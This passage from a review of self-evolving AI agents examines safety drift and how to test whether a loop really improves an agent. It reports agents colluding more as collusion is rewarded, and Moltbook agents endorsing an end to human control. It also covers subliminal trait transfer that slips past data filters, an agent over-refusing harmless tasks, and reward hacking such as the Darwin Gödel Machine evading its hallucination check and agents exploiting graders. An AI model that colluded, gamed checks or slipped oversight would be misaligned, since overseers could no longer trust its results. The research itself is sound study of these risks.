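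When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. Preference tuning against collusion lowered this to 57.1%, and group-relative training lowered it to 35.7%. The protection then wore off as the agents saw collusion rewarded. In one group of trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the agents nearly stopped colluding. Whether collusion spread depended on whether the first few attempts succeeded.

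Training held up better in a bargaining game where some of the eight agents had to push a shared value up and the others down. Over six rounds, agents with preference tuning kept to their roles, while the untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini broke them more and more often. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment is fragile, but this result suggests that the fragility depends on the task and the training. Their experiments also last only three to six rounds and mostly use small models and rewards the researchers chose.

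*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the ATRI team) makes a much stronger claim, that a group of agents can't keep evolving, remain isolated from people and stay equally safe all at once. It argues from the data-processing inequality that an isolated group can't gain information about what people would consider safe. But the inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline.

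They add that rare safe responses may fade in the same way as rare answers in model collapse. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that unreinforced behaviour fades, and it applies only once the behaviour is already rare. A particular loop may or may not lose safety this way.

Wang and colleagues also ran groups of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. One group trained its weights with a method based on Dr. Zero, and the other shared memories. To measure safety, the researchers gave the agents 50 harmful requests with added text designed to break down refusals. In the weight-training group, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the shared-memory group, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because agents repeated each other's errors. The attack already worked quite well at the start, when the score was 3.6, and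 the study made no comparison with ordinary training.

The other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there added to an invented religion about lobsters, and some agreed with posts calling for an end to human control. These are selected posts, with no measure of how common they were or how the same agents behaved earlier, so they can't show that the agents drifted.

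### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing unsafe text from the data before each update may not be enough to prevent drift. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this "subliminal learning".

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A "teacher" model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that visibly refers to cats. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models,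 and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $d$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $Jd$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, and

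$$d \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}Jd\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step may move the student closer to the teacher and never moves it away, even when the input is unrelated to the trait. This is guaranteed only if the two models start from the same weights. The calculation doesn't predict how strongly the trait will show, and in the cat experiment the teacher differs from the student by an instruction, not by its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar shift.

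The effect is real but unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructions of this kind produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Other researchers also see the effect only with LoRA but consider LoRA part of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is usually much weaker. One study did achieve it, using ordinary language instead of numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that the student sometimes develops a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

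Reading a self-evolving agent's training data can't rule out a change in its behaviour. A filter that removes harmful answers can't detect a trait spread over thousands of harmless ones. Such a trait is most likely to transfer when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from them have the same origin, as they usually do in self-training.

But in a single loop, unlike with a teacher and student, a model may simply imitate its own current output. In that case $d$ is zero and there is no trait to pass on. A difference arises when a loop trains the original weights on a later model's answers, as STaR does, or when the model makes its attempts with extra instructions that the training data leave out, as in MASS. Those loops resemble the cat experiment quite closely, but the studies of subliminal learning don't test them. It is also unclear how much of this applies to reinforcement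 learning, which rewards some attempts and penalises others instead of imitating them all.

Repeated updates may weaken a trait instead of strengthening it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that subliminal traits decay slowly over successive generations of models. It also describes a related study of seven traits that were visible in the training text. Those traits mostly faded or held steady, and grew only in rare runs where the model's writing also got worse. In these experiments, people gave the first model its trait, and a loop whose score keeps rewarding a trait might behave differently.

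### How well do the defences work?

Shao and colleagues measured four simple defences. The table gives the percentage of safe replies for Absolute Zero and of refusals for the others.

| Defence | Agent | Before evolution | After evolution | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training at the end of the run | Absolute Zero, 7B | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | SE-Agent | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
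| A safety instruction for the step that picks an answer | AFlow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| An instruction to check outside projects before using them | Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3 | 69.0 |

Safety training recovered almost three quarters of what Absolute Zero had lost, though the total loss was only 18 replies out of 400. This training came after the run, so the result doesn't show whether mixing safety examples into every round would have prevented the decline. The instructions about memories and answers recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The instruction to check outside projects had a large effect, but a fair test would also count how many safe projects the agent then rejected.

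Zhao and colleagues saw that kind of side effect when they mixed examples of refusals into an agent's memory. The agent carried out fewer harmful tasks, but it also completed noticeably fewer harmless ones because it refused too often. An agent that keeps only the changes that raise its task score would therefore tend to discard those memories.

Safety tests after every round would catch some of the drift. The refund agent's behaviour changed between two tests ten rounds apart, so frequent tests matter. If safety falls by one point per round, each version looks about as safe as the last, because one point on a 400-question test is only four replies. But after ten rounds the agent has lost ten points, so each new version should be compared with the starting agent as well as the previous version. A loop that uses the test to select versions may also produce agents that pass it without becoming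 safer, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine got around its check for made-up statements.

The obvious response to a failed test is to restore an earlier version of the agent. Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both recommend this, but neither team measured how well it works. Removing only the faulty part is harder. If the refund agent has already turned its bad rule into a tool or a workflow, deleting the original memory won't remove the behaviour. In a review of agent safety covering 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such later copies of a bad rule, or on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts evolving again. The persistent attacks that worry Lin and colleagues pose the same problem.

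## How can one tell that the loop caused the gain?

Claims that a loop improved an agent often lack a comparison with an ordinarily trained agent. If an agent's score rises from 40% to 55% over ten rounds, the loop may have caused the gain, but ordinary training, extra tries at each question or a better answer format might have raised the score just as much. Several of the safety studies also lacked this comparison, so they could not show that self-evolution had made their agents less safe.

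Assigning credit was already a problem in early self-improving programs. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981, wrote and rated its own problem-solving rules. According to Huxiu, one rule discovered nothing important but earned a near-maximum rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

### A test outside the loop's control

An agent's success rate on its own tasks is poor evidence of improvement, because the proposer that writes the tasks can raise the rate by making them easier. Jiang therefore measures performance on a fixed set of tasks that the proposer can't influence. The agent also shouldn't see the test or its results during the run. In PhysRSI-eval, a set of simulated robot tasks, late-round successes fell from 15 out of 36 to 5 when the agents lost access to the grader. Losing useful feedback may explain some of that drop, but some of the earlier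 successes may have come from exploiting the grader.

Hiding the test doesn't help if its scoring is weak. BenchJack, an audit that Jiang cites, reached near-perfect scores on most of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

A convincing test also needs a score for every round, since an agent that peaked in round four and then declined can still finish above its starting score. But reporting only the best round overstates the gain. If each score varies by about two points through luck, the best score from five equally good rounds will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the round on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

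Separate runs of the same loop also produce different scores, because each starts from a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of two points across runs, and researchers run the loop and a control three times each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a three-point lead could still be due to chance.

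### Controls that cost the same

Each control removes one possible cause of the gain and keeps the rest of the set-up, including the budget.

| Control | What the full loop's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| The starting agent, with more tries at each test task | Learning, as opposed to repeated sampling |
| The same training on a fixed list of tasks | The benefit of choosing or writing tasks |
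| The same loop with a frozen proposer | The benefit of training the proposer |
| The same loop with a frozen verifier | The benefit of updating the verifier |
| The same loop with true answers | The cost of self-generated feedback, since the full loop will usually trail |

Repeated sampling can account for a large gain. On MemGUI-Bench, a set of 128 tasks in Android apps, retrying raised the score of an agent called M3A by 14.9 points. An agent that saves notes between attempts would get some of that benefit even if its notes were useless. A fairer test gives an agent the same number of attempts with and without its memory. With three attempts in both cases, removing the long-term memory of another agent, Agent-S2, lowered its score by 20.0 points, a difference that the number of attempts can't explain.

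In VisPlay, a proposer generates questions about unlabelled images, and the model trains on them. One round with a trained proposer raised a 3-billion-weight model from 30.6 to 44.2, while a frozen, untrained proposer raised it only to 33.8. Training the proposer therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain, a much larger share than in most of the mathematics loops. Another loop chose which charts to train on according to the model's errors. It beat a fixed selection with the same number of checked charts by 2.8 to 4.1 points in every round, which is good evidence that the choice of tasks mattered and not just the amount of data.

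Whether memory helps an agent can also depend on who wrote it. In an experiment with robot agents, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 46.9% of simulated tasks without a library of saved skills, 42.4% with a library it had written itself, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. A study that tested only the library written by Claude could have reported a large gain from memory, even though the agent did worse with its own library than with none.

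An equal budget means counting everything the loop uses, including attempts made to filter tasks, calls to a judge and, for physical robots, scene resets by a person. Jiang lists 13 benchmarks for self-evolution, and only four compare the agent with a non-evolving one on an equal budget. One of them, Flex-RSI, scores the agent on a hidden set of tasks once after each run. Edits to the scaffold raised that score in six of seven paired runs. This is encouraging, but if the edits made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

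### Does the gain last, and does it spread?

An agent could improve on this week's tasks by forgetting last week's, or by learning tricks that work nowhere else. Jiang defines retention as the share of a round's gain that survives later rounds:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{J_{\text{later}} - J_{\text{before}}}{J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average success rate on the tasks the agent practised in that round, measured before the round, just after it, and some rounds later. Retention applies only if the round produced a gain, and it is clipped to the range 0 to 1. Generalisation is the share of unpractised tasks on which the agent improves.

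The success rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| Task | Practised in round 1? | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| C | No | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| D | No | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| E | No | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| F | No | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The average on the practised tasks rises from 30% to 70% and later falls to 60%. The agent keeps 30 of the 40 points it gained, so retention is 75%. After round 1 it has improved on C and F but not on D or E, so generalisation is 50%.

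Generalisation measures how many tasks improve, but not by how much. In the example, the average on the four unpractised tasks rises by only 2.5 points. Some tasks will also appear to improve by chance. If an agent doesn't change and solves each task half the time, ten attempts at each task before the loop and ten after will show an "improvement" on about 41% of tasks. Researchers should test the unchanged agent twice to see how much generalisation appears by chance.

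Few studies measure either quantity. Among self-evolving agents that work with images, screens or robots, Jiang found just one loop that retested the agent on tasks from earlier rounds. Most studies that report scores on new tasks take those tasks from much the same source as the training tasks.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both more systematically. It tested three scaffold-editing methods on six games, which gives 18 combinations. ACE keeps a playbook of advice, AHE also edits tools and code, and HyperAgents has a separate improver that rewrites the agent's code. A program generates new game tasks at a chosen difficulty, so the test doesn't run out of them.

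The agents improved on new tasks of the same difficulty in 16 of the 18 combinations and on harder tasks in 14. When they moved to a different game that mainly tests the same ability, they improved in only 9. Gains could also depend on which game they practised and which they were tested on. With all three methods, agents improved at one reasoning game after practising another, but got worse when the researchers swapped the two games.

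The agents retained what they had learned less reliably. In 8 of the 18 combinations, they did worse when they returned to practised tasks than when they first attempted them. This count isn't directly comparable with the 16 improvements, because the baseline for the replay test is a partly evolved agent, while the baseline for new tasks is the starting agent. Some of the largest percentages can also mislead. AHE's replay score on one game fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the benchmark reports as −179% because it divides the change by the small room left for improvement.

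Varied practice seems to help gains carry over to new tasks. HyperAgents initially scored 0.597 on new combat tasks. It scored 0.772 after practising a single task repeatedly, and 1.433 after practising a different task each time. On another game, though, repeating one task gave a slightly higher score on new tasks of the same difficulty than varied practice did.

### Three ways to get a false gain

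A model that has already seen a benchmark's questions can score well without the skill it is meant to test. Jiang cites a model that answered 43.6% of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, without seeing the pictures. The language model it was built on scored 17.9 points lower, so the model had probably seen the questions during later training. Some robot-control models scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark but 0% on altered versions of its tasks.

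Test questions memorised before the loop raise the starting score too, so contamination alone doesn't explain a rise during the loop. It does explain one if training makes the model better at recalling what it memorised, or if the test questions enter the loop. Testing on new tasks is the best protection against this, provided the tasks are new. Xu and colleagues' generator rejects duplicate task descriptions, but each description includes a random seed, so two different descriptions could still produce the same game.

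Better formatting is a more ordinary cause. Suppose a model solves 60% of questions but gives only 70% of those correct answers in a format the checker can read, so it scores 42%. If training teaches it to use the right format every time, its score rises by 18 points even though its mathematics is no better. Two models in Song and colleagues' experiments gained partly in this way. In Yang's comparison, most of the gains under short length limits came from finishing within the limit. A checker that finds the answer wherever it appears and a generous length limit would remove much of both effects.

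In a farming game, 68% of the changes that AHE kept concerned how it carried out actions, including calling tools, formatting output, retrying and recovering from errors. These changes are useful to anyone running the agent, but they aren't evidence that it plans or reasons better. AHE's score on new farming tasks fell slightly.

Random rewards can raise a model's score even though they contain no information about which answers are right. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than training it with random rewards. A study that compared the trained model only with its starting version would attribute the whole gain to the true rewards. A loop that trains a model on its own votes therefore also needs a comparison with random rewards. It needs tests on more than one model family too, because the effect of random rewards varies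 between families. Jiang treats the starting model as a confound for this reason, so a gain on Qwen alone is weak evidence that a loop's feedback works.

### Is the new agent better at improving agents?

An agent can pass all these tests without becoming any better at producing the next improvement. To test that, researchers need to use the old and new agents as improvers and compare what each can do with the same material:

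1. Give each improver an identical copy of a third agent, the learner.
2. Give both the same budget, tools and feedback.
3. Let each produce an improved version of the learner without seeing the final test.
4. Score the two results on that hidden test, and repeat with several seeds.

In the notation of *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, $L_0$ is the shared learner, $P(L_0)$ is what improver $P$ makes of it, and $J$ is the test score. The new improver $P'$ is better if

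$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

The old and new improvers should start with the same learner, because gains from different starting levels may not be comparable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends giving the learner the same weights and memory in both tests, while each improver keeps its own update code and any notes about how to improve agents. Running the new improver again without its notes then shows how much the notes contributed.

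MASS, which trained a model to organise copies of itself, shows why a model's roles need to be measured separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the updated model did the tasks, designed the workflows and judged the results, so the overall gain combines changes in all three roles. The ignition test of AIDE² compared two improvers directly but found no clear difference between them.

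Xu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on the combat game, using an existing agent that scored 0.751. The agent scored 1.207 after a run with a fixed improver and 1.326 after a run in which the improver could also edit itself. Self-editing added about a fifth of the total gain, though on only one game. In their main experiment, HyperAgents was also free to edit its improver, but none of the 345 changes it kept did so.

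### Can agents write better training algorithms?

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can improve training code, an ability it would need to improve its own training. The agent gets four hours and one powerful chip to rewrite the training code in a research project, and it can check its ideas on a substitute for the final test that takes less compute. The researchers then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a hidden evaluator. They run the project's original code with the same budget for comparison.

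The benchmark covers ten projects, including reinforcement learning, image generation and removing unneeded weights from a model. A score of 0 means a useless model, 0.1 matches the original code, and 1 is the best possible result. Six AI systems at various effort settings produced 290 results in August 2026, which averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 0.250. In 124 cases the agent did worse than the original code or produced nothing usable.

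Two of the ten projects raise the average a lot. The other eight average about 0.12, barely above the existing code's score. In one of the two, several agents got perfect scores by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzle boards, computed the best move at each step and trained the model on those moves. That was a sensible solution, but it wouldn't help an agent on tasks where no program can compute the best move.

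Of the 263 submissions that made a change the researchers could classify, 141 altered only such things as training length, learning rate or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed the learning method, meaning what the model learned from or how it learned. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Leaving out the puzzle project narrows the gap to 0.182 versus 0.128. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the higher scores may not be due to the change itself.

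AI4AI-Bench tests one step of recursion. A better algorithm for training a small model might help to train the next agent, but the benchmark never uses the algorithm to retrain the agent that wrote it, or has the retrained agent write another. In their September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues also found no study that established reliably accelerating self-improvement. They list independent validation among the main constraints, along with the quality of feedback and the way updates interact.

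### Research that people assign

AI companies now report how much of their own research can be done by agents, which is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results vary widely by type of task, with agents failing 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

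Doubling the success rate in seven months made the agents much more useful for research. But people choose these tasks and decide what to do with the results. In a September company post reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

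A closed loop would have to get through many such tasks without help. If five in a row had to succeed, each with an independent 46% chance, the loop would finish about 2% of the time. Retrying failed tasks would improve those odds, but only if the agent could recognise the failures.

The cause of the rise from 23% to 46% is also unclear. The agents improved, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them, and people helped build the newer models. To test for recursive improvement, OpenAI could give the March and October agents the same partly trained model, the same computing budget and no human help, then use a hidden test to compare the models they produce.
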